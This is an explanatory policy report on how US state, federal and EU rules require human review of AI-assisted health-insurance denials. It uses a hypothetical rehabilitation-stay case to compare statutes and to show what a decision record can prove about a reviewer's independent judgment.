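# Documenting human oversight of AI in health insurance: what counts as evidence and what regulators can require

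## How a health insurer decides a case, and where software enters

Health insurers in the United States often check whether care is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. This check, called utilization review, can take place before, during or after treatment. Insurers handle millions of claims a year and have long automated part of the work, as KFF, a health policy research organisation, explains in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Newer tools learn from past decisions, predict whether a request meets the insurer's criteria, and write text.

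Several states and some federal programmes require a qualified person to make or review denials on medical grounds. These rules are meant to ensure that the person can disagree with the software and does so when it is wrong. An outsider can't easily tell whether that happened in a given case, as following one case through an insurer shows.

### One request, from submission to appeal

A hypothetical 79-year-old woman broke her hip and moved from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing care and rehabilitation. Her insurer approved the first two weeks, and the facility is now asking for 14 more days. The process described below is typical, but insurers organise their work differently.

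**Submission.** Staff at the facility send a form, the doctor's order and some therapy notes. Because she is already there, this is concurrent review. Review before she arrived would have been prior authorization, and review after she goes home would be retrospective review. The insurer usually can't open her full medical record. It relies on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). So someone has selected what goes into the file before the insurer's software reads it.

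**Intake.** The insurer matches the request to her policy and turns the documents into data. The best public description of the software used at this step comes from insurers' answers to a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are state insurance regulators. In the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, one company described a vendor's system that converts faxes into structured data, divides them into blocks by meaning and pulls out clinical facts such as the reason for treatment.

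**Routing.** The case then joins a queue. NAIC's *Utilization Review and Benefit Determination Model Act* (2012), a template for state laws, has separate procedures for standard and expedited requests, so a person or a program must sort the urgent cases from the rest. Software can rank cases by urgency or difficulty and send them to particular reviewers, which affects who reads a case and how soon. It can also approve some cases immediately. One insurer told NAIC that its model would either approve a request automatically or pass it to a human for normal review, and that it was not meant to deny requests.

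**Nurse review.** A nurse compares the file with the insurer's clinical criteria to judge whether the patient can walk safely, still needs daily therapy, and could get the same care at home. In a common arrangement, the nurse may approve the stay but must send a doubtful case to a physician. Software can find the relevant passages, summarise them and suggest an answer. In this report, a recommendation is any output that suggests an outcome, a priority or a wording to a human reviewer.

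**Physician review.** The doubtful case goes to a medical director, the physician whom the insurer employs or contracts to take responsibility for medical-necessity denials. Some states, such as Illinois, reserve these denials for a "clinical peer", a reviewer whose licence, and often specialty, is comparable to the requesting provider's (the exact definition varies by state). If the physician refuses the 14 days, or grants only five, the result is an adverse determination. NAIC's model act on external review expressly includes a "continued stay" in its definition of that term, and the Arizona Legislature's *20-2501. Definitions; scope* covers reducing or terminating a service as well as denying it. "Denial" is the usual shorthand for all of these.

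**Notice.** The insurer sends the patient and the facility a letter with its decision, its reasons and how to appeal. Software can draft this letter and other messages to members, such as requests for missing records.

**Appeal.** The patient can ask the insurer to reconsider a denial. If she has private coverage and loses the appeal, she can ask for external review by an entity independent of the plan. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal rules. Software may summarise the file for the person who hears the appeal, and patients and doctors use similar tools to write their appeals.

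Software has three uses that matter for human oversight: it drafts text for members, ranks or routes cases, and recommends a decision or summarises the case for a reviewer, whether at the first decision or on appeal. The decision record is everything the insurer stores about the case (inputs, recommendation, software version, and the reviewer's actions, reasons and notice).

### Rules, predictions and generated text

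In *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*, slides for the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, Rogers and Jones (2026) use "automation" for any tool that supplements or replaces human action or decision making. This broad usage covers at least three kinds of software, which go wrong in different ways.

A fixed rule does what a programmer wrote in advance. For example, an insurer might approve any request for up to seven more days of care if the form is complete and the patient had surgery within the past month. Anyone with access to the rule can read it, and the same inputs always give the same result, though the rule may still be a bad one.

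A predictive model learns a pattern from past cases and returns a score. The vendor system described above includes such a model, which compares a patient's attributes with earlier authorizations that clinicians had reviewed and estimates the probability that the new request is medically necessary. It approves the request if the probability is above a set threshold. The score comes without a medical reason, which makes it hard to dispute. The model can also repeat errors in the earlier decisions, and it is limited to the data it has. Stanford Health Policy points out that tools that estimate when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have information about the patient's support at home. For a 79-year-old woman with a mended hip, that support may determine whether she can leave safely.

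A language model produces text. It can condense 60 pages of therapy notes into a paragraph or turn a denial code into a polite letter. Its typical errors are fluent sentences that the record does not support and fluent summaries that omit something important.

Insurers combine these. In the vendor system, software extracts facts from faxed documents for use in both the rules that approve requests and the clinicians' manual review. A sound rule can still give the wrong answer if the software misread a date at intake. An insurer that describes its decision step to a regulator only as "rules-based" therefore leaves out the software that extracted the facts.

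### Deciding, checking and approving

Suppose the software recommends denying the 14 days. Its summary correctly states that the patient walks 50 metres with a frame, her pain is under control, and the wound has healed. But it leaves out a therapist's note that she fell on day 11 and lives alone up two flights of stairs.

What the medical director does next could be any of the following:

- **Deciding.** She reads the therapy notes, finds the fall, weighs it and forms her own view of whether the patient needs the stay. She might still deny it, perhaps because home care would be enough.
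- **Checking.** She starts from the recommendation, opens the notes that the summary cites and confirms that each fact is correct. She doesn't find the fall, because nothing she was checking led to it.
- **Approving.** She reads the summary, finds it plausible and signs.

Each of these can end with the same denial, the same signature and the same time of day in the file. The signature shows who took responsibility, and the timestamp shows when. If the system also stored the time she opened the file, the record shows how long she took to sign. Seven minutes could be all reading, or one minute of reading and a phone call. A short review might also be the right length for a simple case. The issue is whether she would have reached a different answer had the recommendation been different, and neither the signature nor the timestamp shows that.

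The particular worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. Agreement alone does not establish this bias, because a reviewer who thinks independently will also agree with correct recommendations.

*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford policy brief (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), describes a "toothless human-in-the-loop": a medical professional reviews every denial, as the law often requires, but not thoroughly enough to catch mistakes. Summaries are a particular concern, because software that assembles the evidence can give a reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer before she reads anything else. Reviewers may also lack the time, expertise or incentive to disagree with the software, and insurers may press them to follow it to cut costs. The brief presents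 these as concerns and acknowledges that there is little hard evidence on how well the tools work in insurance.

Mello and colleagues propose changing the order of work. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses more complex ones without an AI-made summary and recommended denial in front of her. They accept that this saves less time. The change would remove the most obvious source of influence, but an attestation is still the insurer's own word, and a regulator would need some way to test it.

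### Who supervises which plan

Who could ask for such a test depends on who pays for the coverage. The table follows the account that KFF gives.

| Coverage | Main supervisor | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Insured plans, where the insurer bears the cost of claims | State insurance regulators | If a private employer sponsors the plan, federal claims rules apply too |
| Self-insured employer plans, where the employer bears the cost | US Department of Labor, under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) | ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance law and would probably override state AI rules on claims review |
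| Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare | Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) | Federal rules forbid medical-necessity decisions by software that ignores individual circumstances |
| Medicaid managed care | States together with CMS | States set many requirements through contracts, which CMS reviews and approves |

Most workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, so a strict state law may not apply to them. At 79, the patient in the example might well be in Medicare Advantage, which CMS oversees. One insurer may serve all four groups, possibly with the same review tool, and answer to a different authority for each.

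*Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), from the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), reports that states, plans and providers all use AI and rules-based algorithms to speed up prior authorization in Medicaid. But states and the federal government say they have limited insight into how Medicaid payers use the technology, according to Healthcare Dive's coverage of a MACPAC meeting.

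### How common the software is

The NAIC survey is the fullest count of AI use in private insurance. Sixteen states sent it in October 2024 under their authority to examine insurers' conduct, and asked for answers by January 2025. It went to large insurers and to those with a significant share of a surveyed market. Of the 93 companies that took part, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning.

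That figure is easy to overinterpret because it covers any use, including marketing and fraud detection. The survey's definition excludes some fixed-rule tools, such as scorecards that always map the same characteristics to the same decision, but includes some ordinary statistical models. The survey also covered only major medical and student policies, not Medicare Advantage or Medicaid.

The answers on utilization review are more useful. Among the 76 companies that sell individual major medical policies:

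- 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 29 of these had it in production;
- 9 gave the same answer about reviewing requests for denial, with 4 in production;
- 54 were using, planning or exploring AI somewhere in utilization management, and 14 of those named concurrent review, the kind that the nursing-facility patient faces.

The survey's executive summary overstates the result when it reports that 12% "use AI for denying prior authorizations", since five of those nine companies were still at the research stage. But the low number doesn't prove that software plays no part in denials. A tool that approves the easy cases and passes on the rest, or one that summarises a file for a physician, can influence a denial even when the insurer truthfully answers "no" to the survey question.

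NAIC also asked companies to classify their AI processes as full automation, "augmentation" (the model suggests an answer and a human decides) or "support" (the model gives information but no suggested answer). Of 84 companies, 57 reported at least some augmentation and 30 at least some full automation. These figures cover every part of the business, so they don't show how many companies use AI in these ways for medical decisions. One respondent called the question "very poorly worded" and asked whether Outlook's spelling algorithms counted.

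Most of the companies reported testing their models and having governance principles. Of the same 84, 63 said they tested outcomes for bias, 64 tested for drift (a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change), 59 audited their models and 69 documented accuracy. The summary memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, gives the drift figure as 63. About 92% had governance principles modelled on NAIC's. Only 11 of the 48 companies that answered said they told doctors and other providers how and when they used AI.

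All of this comes from insurers' own answers. The states agreed not to use the answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law, which probably encouraged candour but also meant that a wrong answer had few consequences. Some of the figures are inconsistent. In one place, 18 companies said they had AI in production for prior authorization, but the 29 mentioned above said so for approvals in the individual market alone. It seems best to treat the survey as a rough guide to what AI is in use, and as weak evidence of how well anyone controls it.

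It is even weaker on human reviewers, because the testing questions are about models. A company can test for bias, drift and accuracy every month without learning whether its physicians ever disagree with the software. One respondent did mention tools that monitor decision times to detect possible automation bias. Another described a daily audit of software that classifies documents and extracts data from them. If a human corrects a field, the company counts a model error, and if accuracy falls below a threshold, it retrains the model. This works only if the humans actually check the output. If they stopped, corrections would fall and measured accuracy would rise.

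## What the laws say the human reviewer must do

States and federal agencies have tried several kinds of rules to keep a human in charge of denials. Some specify who must decide, while others specify what the reviewer must read, require her to use her own judgment, or limit what software may do. One statute often combines two or three of these, so a state can appear under more than one heading below.

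An example makes the wordings easier to compare. A doctor asks an insurer to approve in advance a patient's two-week stay in a rehabilitation facility. The insurer's software summarises the request and recommends a denial. A medical director with the right licence and specialty opens the file for 40 seconds, reads the summary but none of the medical records, and approves the denial.

If everyone accepts these facts, only the law is in question. None of the rules below sets a minimum review time, so a 40-second review isn't a violation in itself. The 40 seconds matter because they leave no time for anything except the summary.

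### A qualified person must make the denial

In Illinois, the clinical-peer rule for medical-necessity denials applies even when the insurer uses an algorithm in its review. *HB2472*, now *Public Act 103-0656*, added this requirement. The federal rule for Medicaid managed care, section 438.210 of the federal regulations (eCFR), is looser. It requires "an individual who has appropriate expertise" in the patient's needs to make any decision to deny a service or authorise less than the provider asked for.

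The 40-second denial meets both rules, provided the medical director counts as a clinical peer in Illinois or has the right expertise for Medicaid. A lawyer for the patient could argue that someone who only approves a recommendation hasn't "made" the decision, but the wording of the rules gives that argument little support. A denial is usually attributed to the person who had the authority to issue it and whose name is on it, and here that is the medical director.

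These rules are still useful because they bar insurers from letting software deny requests with no clinician involved and from assigning the review to someone who doesn't know the field. But they don't govern how a qualified reviewer reaches her decision.

### The reviewer must consider named materials

The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) goes further by specifying what the reviewer must consider. A licensed physician or other licensed professional must evaluate the clinical issues "by reviewing and considering" the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history (where applicable) and the patient's individual circumstances. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) contains almost the same sentence.

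A medical director who reads only a summary of these things may not have reviewed and considered them. If the software left the treating doctor's recommendation out of the summary, she never considered it, and the insurer broke the rule. This is the clearest violation under any of the state wordings, and whether it occurs depends on what the software omits.

It is unclear whether reading a summary that covered all the named materials would satisfy the laws. The insurer would point out that neither legislature required the reviewer to read original documents. A referral letter also summarizes the patient's history, and insurers often have little else.

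The argument that reviewers must open the patient's records seems stronger. Both statutes separately require the software to base its determination on the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Legislators therefore treated the software's use of this material and the human's review of it as two duties. If the physician could meet the second duty by reading what the software produced, it would add very little to the first. No court has settled the point under either state's statute, and an insurer that wanted to be safe would have its reviewers open the records.

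This type of clause can ensure only that the reviewer opens the records. A medical director who spends ten minutes in the file and reads every named item has complied, even if they then follow the recommendation out of habit.

### Software may not be the only ground

Under the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635* (2026), a company doing utilization review may use AI for a first look at a prior authorization request, but not "as the sole basis" for a decision to deny, delay or downgrade the request on medical grounds. Downgrading means treating an urgent request as standard or substituting a lower-level service. Nebraska has a similar rule, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). Whether the 40-second denial breaks such a rule depends almost entirely on what "sole" means.

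On a narrow reading, the rule bans only automatic denials. It would not apply when a medical director signs a denial that the software recommended, however little thought she gave it, because the director and the software both caused the denial.

Another Iowa requirement is a reason to doubt that a signature satisfies the sole-basis rule. From January 2027, the state will also require a qualified reviewer, or a clinical peer if the requesting provider isn't a physician, to make every denial or downgrade. If a signature satisfied the sole-basis rule, that rule would then seem redundant, and courts are usually reluctant to read a provision that way. This objection isn't decisive, because the sole-basis rule would still have a small effect of its own: it covers delays, which the reviewer requirement doesn't mention.

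Under a wider reading, the denial was unlawful because the software was the sole basis for the medical director's decision. Everything she knew about the patient came from the software, and so did the suggested answer. Her signature recorded the decision but not her reasons for it.

The insurer can still reply that the decision had three further grounds. The patient's own doctor supplied the facts in the summary, the insurer's clinical criteria determined what those facts meant, and the medical director brought 20 years of training to them. Whether this reply works depends on whether a summary of the records counts as part of the software's contribution or only as a way of reading the records, and Iowa's legislators didn't define "basis".

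The wider reading also has a built-in weakness. "Sole" refers to the number of grounds, not their weight, so a reviewer can follow the software's recommendations almost completely without ever relying on them "solely". If the medical director had opened one therapy note for five seconds, the software would no longer have been the only ground on any reading, even if it still determined the outcome.

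Washington's slightly different version is probably easier to satisfy. AI may not be "the sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, and algorithms may not deny care on medical grounds "without human review". A means is an instrument, so the medical director's approval is more naturally called a second means of denying the request than a second basis for the denial. The 40 seconds she spent on the request are also human review in the ordinary sense. If the denial is unlawful in Washington, it is because of the clause on named materials.

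Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes new laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota in similar terms, as bans on using AI alone to deny care without human review. A rule that required only human review would still allow a reviewer to sign off on a denial in 40 seconds.

Texas avoided the word "solely". Its law, as quoted by the American Medical Association, says that a reviewer's automated system may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", though insurers may use such systems for administrative support and to detect fraud. "Partly" extends the ban to denials that a system does not make alone, but it is still unclear what counts as "making" a determination. If recommending a denial counts as partly making it, then the 40-second denial is unlawful in Texas, and so is a denial by a physician who saw the same recommendation and carefully reviewed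 the case for an hour. If a recommendation only supports the physician's decision, both denials are lawful. Under either reading, the length and quality of the physician's review do not affect whether the denial is lawful.

The laws also differ in which software they cover. Iowa's clause covers only AI-based systems, so a fixed rule that recommends denying any second rehabilitation request within a year may fall outside it, even if reviewers follow the rule closely. California's law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Washington defines AI by reference to machine learning, but its separate sentence on algorithms covers most of the software that definition leaves out.

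The laws also differ in which kinds of review they cover. California's law expressly covers requests that insurers review before, during or after treatment. Iowa's and Washington's laws address prior authorization, so an insurer could argue that their AI clauses don't protect a patient who is already in a nursing facility and needs more days there.

### The reviewer must use independent medical judgment

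The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the shortest of the statutes and perhaps the most demanding, regulates how the reviewer reaches a decision. Before an insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization request on medical grounds, its medical director must "individually review the denial". In each review, the director must exercise "independent medical judgment" and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

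Arizona's rule also uses "solely," but applies it to what the medical director relied on when she approved the denial. Iowa's rule applies it to the basis for the company's decision, so the company can cite the physician's approval as a basis besides the software. In Arizona, the director's approval can't be one of the things she relied on, so the narrow reading that protects the insurer in Iowa doesn't work. The 40-second denial probably breaks the Arizona rule because the director had only one source, which contained a recommendation, and she followed it.

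The insurer would say that she relied on the facts in the summary and used the recommendation only as a prompt. That defence is hard to disprove, and it would get stronger if she had opened even one other document. At that point the case would depend on the words "independent medical judgment", which the act doesn't define. They could mean at least the following:

- she was free to disagree, with no quota or penalty for doing so;
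- she formed her own opinion of the patient's needs, whatever she had read first;
- she formed that opinion before she saw the recommendation, or would have formed the same one without it.

The 40-second denial might be lawful under the first meaning, but it almost certainly isn't under the second, because 40 seconds with a summary is too little time to form one's own opinion about a rehabilitation stay. The last meaning is closest to what people worried about automation bias have in mind, but the Arizona act doesn't require an insurer to hide the recommendation from the reviewer or delay showing it. The duty is to review "the denial", which suggests that someone or something has already proposed one.

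The act never mentions AI. According to the American Medical Association, earlier versions of the bill focused on AI, but the legislature removed that focus over several drafts. The act is therefore broader than a rule about software. Its phrase "any other source" covers a language model, a fixed rule, an outside vendor and the nurse who looked at the file first, so regulators don't have to argue about whether a particular tool counts as AI.

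The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) uses nearly the same words but adds an exception. The person who makes a denial must either know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. They must also exercise independent medical judgment, unless they have consulted a specialist. Whether or not they consult one, they may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

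The exception is understandable, since a generalist who asks a cardiologist about a heart problem is supposed to defer to the answer. Oddly, though, a Utah reviewer who consults a specialist has no duty to exercise her own judgment but still can't rely on the specialist's recommendation alone. It's unclear what else she needs. The sensible reading is that she must look at something in the patient's file, because adding the software's recommendation to the specialist's still leaves her with only recommendations. But she might argue that, with two of them, neither was her sole source.

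Summaries of the Utah law tend to make it sound stricter than it is. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a duty to decide using independent judgment "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations". That wording does not appear in the statute, and the paper leaves out the exception.

Arizona and Utah require the reviewer to exercise independent judgment but do not list what the reviewer must read. Washington and California list the materials to consider but do not expressly require the reviewer to reach an independent conclusion from them. A statute with both requirements would be harder to satisfy with a 40-second review than any of these four.

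### Software may not replace the reviewer's judgment

The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) allows software to "participate in decision-making processes", but the software may not issue a denial to a patient until a qualified person or review company has conducted a utilization review "in which a clinical peer participates". It may never "supersede the judgment" of that peer.

The 40-second denial probably meets this. The medical director took part, if only briefly, and she agreed with the software. The clearest case of software superseding her judgment would be if she approved the stay and the system sent a denial anyway. It would stretch "supersede" a long way to say that the software's output took the place of her judgment because she had none of her own. The clause protects physicians who disagree with the software, but it does very little about physicians who have stopped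 disagreeing.

An earlier version of the Georgia General Assembly's bill barred software from being "the sole basis" of a denial and from superseding the clinical peer's judgment. The final text kept the second rule and replaced the first with a requirement that a clinical peer participate. The preamble still describes the act as a ban on decisions "based solely on" AI, although the operative section no longer contains those words. The operative section also doesn't contain the "review and approval" by a licensed provider that Silverboard and colleagues attribute to it, so a clinical peer could participate in a review without approving the result.

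Under California's law as enacted, a tool must not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking", though people often describe the law with a different verb. The enacted wording is somewhat better for the patient because software can supplant decision-making by doing all of it, even if nobody ever disagrees. A physician who approves summaries at 40 seconds each may no longer really be making decisions. Maryland's 2025 law similarly bars tools from replacing the judgment of health care providers, as the American Medical Association paraphrases it.

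California's statute is less clear about whose decision-making it protects. Elsewhere, it usually uses "provider" to mean the doctor or hospital that makes the request, and calls the insurer's reviewer "a licensed physician or a licensed health care professional". If "provider" has the same meaning in this clause, the clause would stop software from overriding the treating doctor but would not apply to the insurer's medical director. The text also supports the more common assumption that the clause covers the insurer's reviewer.

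Under a stronger provision of the California law, the tool "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on medical grounds, in whole or in part, regardless of the other provisions. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises this as a ban on using AI as the "sole means" of denial, but the provision doesn't contain the word "sole" and bans all denials by software. Whether the 40-second case falls under the ban still depends, as with the word "made" in Illinois, on whether the medical director denied the care herself or her approval was a formality after the software had denied it.

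### Medicare Advantage

CMS set its requirements for Medicare Advantage plans in a 2023 rule that took effect in January 2024. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, plans may use algorithms and AI in coverage decisions, but must base medical-necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or other health professional with expertise appropriate to the service must also review those decisions.

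In February 2024 CMS sent plans written answers to their questions about the rule. It said a plan may use software to assist with a decision but remains responsible for following the rule. A plan doesn't comply if it uses a tool that bases decisions on a larger data set without considering the patient's own history, her doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. In an example close to the case of the nursing-facility patient in the previous section, CMS said a plan may use software to predict how long someone will need care after a hospital stay, but can't end the care on the prediction alone. The plan has to reassess the patient's condition before it sends the notice ending care.

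This standard is more useful than the word "solely" alone, because CMS named the required step. If the summary in the 40-second case amounted to "patients like this one need 14 days, and day 14 has passed", the denial would break the rule even with the medical director's signature. If the summary reported the patient's own test results from that morning, it is much less clear whether the denial would break the rule. The decision would rest on individual circumstances, a suitable physician would have reviewed it, and the guidance doesn't require her to read the underlying notes herself or decide before seeing a recommendation.

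In November 2024, CMS proposed adding a requirement for the 2026 contract year that plans provide services equitably whether a human or an automated system was involved. The final rule of April 2025 left this out. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, CMS noted the broad interest in the subject and said it would keep considering future rules. The 2023 requirements for reviewers did not change, because the dropped proposal was about equitable access. In May 2026, Silverboard and colleagues still described the guardrails in much the same terms, called federal guidance on insurers' use of AI "relatively sparse", and noted that many states had copied the guardrails into their own laws.

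### What applies now

Several of these rules are very recent, and some haven't started. The table gives the dates and the result of the example for each.

| Rule | In force from | Does the 40-second denial comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, clinical peer | 2025, with some related changes in 2026 | Yes, if the medical director is a clinical peer |
| Medicaid managed care | Already in force | Yes, if she has appropriate expertise |
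| Medicare Advantage | January 2024 | Not if a prediction was the only ground; otherwise unclear |
| California | January 1, 2025 | Not if the summary left out a named item; otherwise unclear |
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | As in California |
| Arizona | After June 30, 2026 | Probably not |
| Iowa, sole basis | July 1, 2026 | Depends on the reading of "sole basis" |
| Iowa, qualified reviewer | Requests from January 1, 2027 | Yes, if her specialty and training match |
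| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Probably not, though less clear if she consulted a specialist |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | Probably yes |

News From The States reported that Iowa's governor signed the bill on May 13, 2026. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) gives the July date for the bill's sole-basis rule. The new qualified reviewer will have to be a physician in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor, with the training to treat the patient's condition. The reviewer must also sign a written statement of the specific reasons for the denial, which is more informative than an approval code, though someone else may write it. The Illinois dates come from the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5395* (2024), which amended the state's provisions on algorithmic review that year.

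Other state laws take effect on August 25, 2026 in Minnesota, October 1, 2026 in Alabama and January 1, 2027 in Colorado, according to Manatt Health. Silverboard and colleagues say Alabama's law is close to the Medicare Advantage guardrails and requires decisions to be based on the patient's history and circumstances as the treating provider presents them.

A few states have also begun to regulate downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. Since July 2026, insurers in Indiana may not downcode a claim based solely on AI unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record. Because the rule specifies the medical record, it is harder to satisfy with a summary. Illinois has passed a downcoding law that requires physician-led clinical review, but it doesn't take effect until 2028.

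On July 2, 2026, the National Law Review listed Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 as pending and Pennsylvania's House Bill 1925 as tabled since May, while bills in New Hampshire and Louisiana had died. Pennsylvania's bill resembles Georgia's ban on superseding the reviewer. Manatt Health included Pennsylvania, but not Oklahoma, among the seven states whose legislatures were still in session, so Pennsylvania's bill has the better chance of passing this year.

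### How European law treats "solely"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also uses the troublesome word "solely". It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, and stricter conditions apply to health data. A refusal to pay for rehabilitation would very likely count as significant.

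The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together the EU's data protection authorities, explained in *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) what human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated. A company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture, and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

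The 40-second denial would probably fail this test. The medical director had authority and competence, but she considered only a summary, and if she handles most files this way, she has little influence on the outcomes. The test matches the wider of the two possible readings of Iowa's law and includes a requirement like Washington's about the materials reviewed. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they don't specify how much influence is enough.

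The EU's Court of Justice has gone further than most of the American wordings by considering how heavily people rely on an output, not only whether they relied on anything else. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency produced a score and a bank made the formal decision on a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it. The analogy is untested for health insurance, but a vendor's recommendation to deny care might likewise come under Article 22 if the insurer's reviewers rely on it that heavily, even though a human signs each denial.

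The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, though probably not for this kind of decision. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims or prior authorization, so a private insurer's tool for recommending denials may fall outside it. A separate entry on public benefits and services, including healthcare, could cover some public insurers.

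Those duties were to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on this list and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

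## What the record of a single decision can show

Compliance with several of these laws depends on what the medical director read when reviewing a case, or on whether the judgment was her own. A regulator's examiner usually arrives months later and can rely only on the decision record and the medical director's memory of one file among thousands. How much the record can prove depends on which parts of it the insurer kept.

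### The parts of a record

| Part of the record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents, frozen as they stood at the time | What the insurer could have known that day | Whether the reviewer read them |
| Clinical criteria, with their edition or date | Which standard the insurer applied | Whether the reviewer applied it sensibly |
| Recommendation, with software version and confidence score | What the software suggested, and how strongly | Whether it influenced the reviewer |
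| Documents the reviewer opened, in order | Which pages were on her screen, and whether the recommendation came first | Whether she read them |
| Any view she noted before seeing the recommendation | That she had an opinion at that point | Whether a summary or a nurse's note had already shaped it |
| Reasons in her own words | Which facts she gives as grounds, so that others can check them | Whether those were her real grounds |
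| Final decision | What the insurer refused, and whether this matches the recommendation | Why it matches |
| Reviewer's identity and qualifications | Whether a suitable person was responsible | What that person did |

The insurer has to save the clinical documents as they stood when the medical director made her decision, because a nursing facility keeps sending new notes. If the record only links to the current file, she might appear to have ignored a report that arrived the next day. The insurer also has to save the recommendation as it appeared on her screen, since a red banner reading "does not meet criteria" might have swayed her. A confidence score of 0.9 that only the vendor could see could not have influenced her decision.

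The best evidence of independent judgment in a single file is the view the reviewer recorded before seeing the AI's recommendation. If a medical director wrote "home care looks sufficient" before she saw a recommendation to deny, the idea didn't come from the recommendation. If she wrote "approve" and then denied the request, the examiner can ask what changed her mind.

### Two records of the same denial

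In the earlier example of the 79-year-old woman with the broken hip, the software recommended denying her 14 more days in the nursing facility. Its summary left out her fall and the stairs at home. The medical director denied the stay.

The short record contains her name, the time (10:42) and one sentence from a menu: "Clinical information does not support continued skilled nursing care."

The full record has the same name, time and result. It also contains the documents as they stood that morning, the edition of the criteria, the software's summary and recommendation with the version number, and the medical director's board certification. The system withheld the summary and the recommendation until she had entered a first view. At 10:31, after opening the therapy notes, she wrote: "Unsure. Fell on day 11, lives alone, two flights of stairs. Can she manage them?" Her final reasons read:

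"The software's summary omits the fall. She slipped on a wet bathroom floor and was not hurt. On day 13 she climbed two flights with a therapist standing by. Her daughter will stay with her for two weeks, and home physiotherapy can start on Thursday. She no longer needs daily skilled care in a facility."

| Examiner's question | Short record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Who denied the stay, and when? | Yes | Yes |
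| Was she qualified? | Only from other sources | Yes |
| Did software recommend the denial? | No | Yes |
| Did the insurer have the note about the fall? | No | Yes |
| Did the medical director know about the fall? | No | Yes, before she saw the recommendation |
| Why didn't the fall change the result? | No | Yes, and the examiner can check the day 13 note |
| Had she decided before she saw the recommendation? | No | Yes: she was still unsure |
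| Would she have approved the stay if the software had recommended approval? | No | No |

("Yes" means that the examiner could answer the question from the file.)

The short record doesn't prove that the review was poor. The physician could have read every note, phoned the therapist and then picked the same sentence from the menu. An examiner who treated every short record as a sign of a careless review would sometimes punish bad note-taking. But the insurer couldn't use this record to show that the review was careful, either.

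The full record shows that the medical director knew the most important fact against the recommendation and had a medical answer to it. That would do much to satisfy Arizona's independent-judgment rule. The record doesn't show that the denial was correct, since the daughter might have been able to stay for only two days. It also doesn't rule out some influence from the software, because the medical director was unsure at 10:31, then saw a recommendation to deny, and was sure by 10:42. The stair test probably convinced her, but proving that would require tests across many cases.

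### Reasons written after the fact

A medical director might type her reasons before she clicks "deny", at the end of the day for 30 cases together, or three months later when the patient appeals. Reasons written after the appeal may be honest, but by then she knows what the dispute is about. If it concerns a patient's fall, she will naturally mention the fall, whether or not she considered it when she made the decision.

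An insurer can lock the reasons when it sends the decision, and store anything written later as a dated addition. This takes almost no extra time if the medical director would have written reasons anyway, and requires no new information about the patient.

Locking proves when she wrote the reasons, but she may have written them to justify a recommendation she had already accepted. She can read a recommended denial, agree with it and then look for supporting facts, all within two minutes. The obvious remedy is for her to note a first view before the recommendation appears. If each note takes a minute and she handles 30 doubtful cases a day, this takes half an hour of her day. She may also feel committed to a hasty first answer.

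The privacy risk is mainly to the physician. Together, the notes list every time she changed her mind or disagreed with the software, and a manager could use that list to pressure her. An insurer that wants honest notes would have to keep them from the people who set her targets.

### Reasons written by the software

*AI Use in Prior Authorization Decisions Requires Advanced Oversight* (2026), by FTI Consulting, a firm that advises health plans, describes platforms that use generative AI to "draft approval or denial rationale language." It mentions them among tools for doctors and hospitals, but an insurer could use the same function to explain its own denials.

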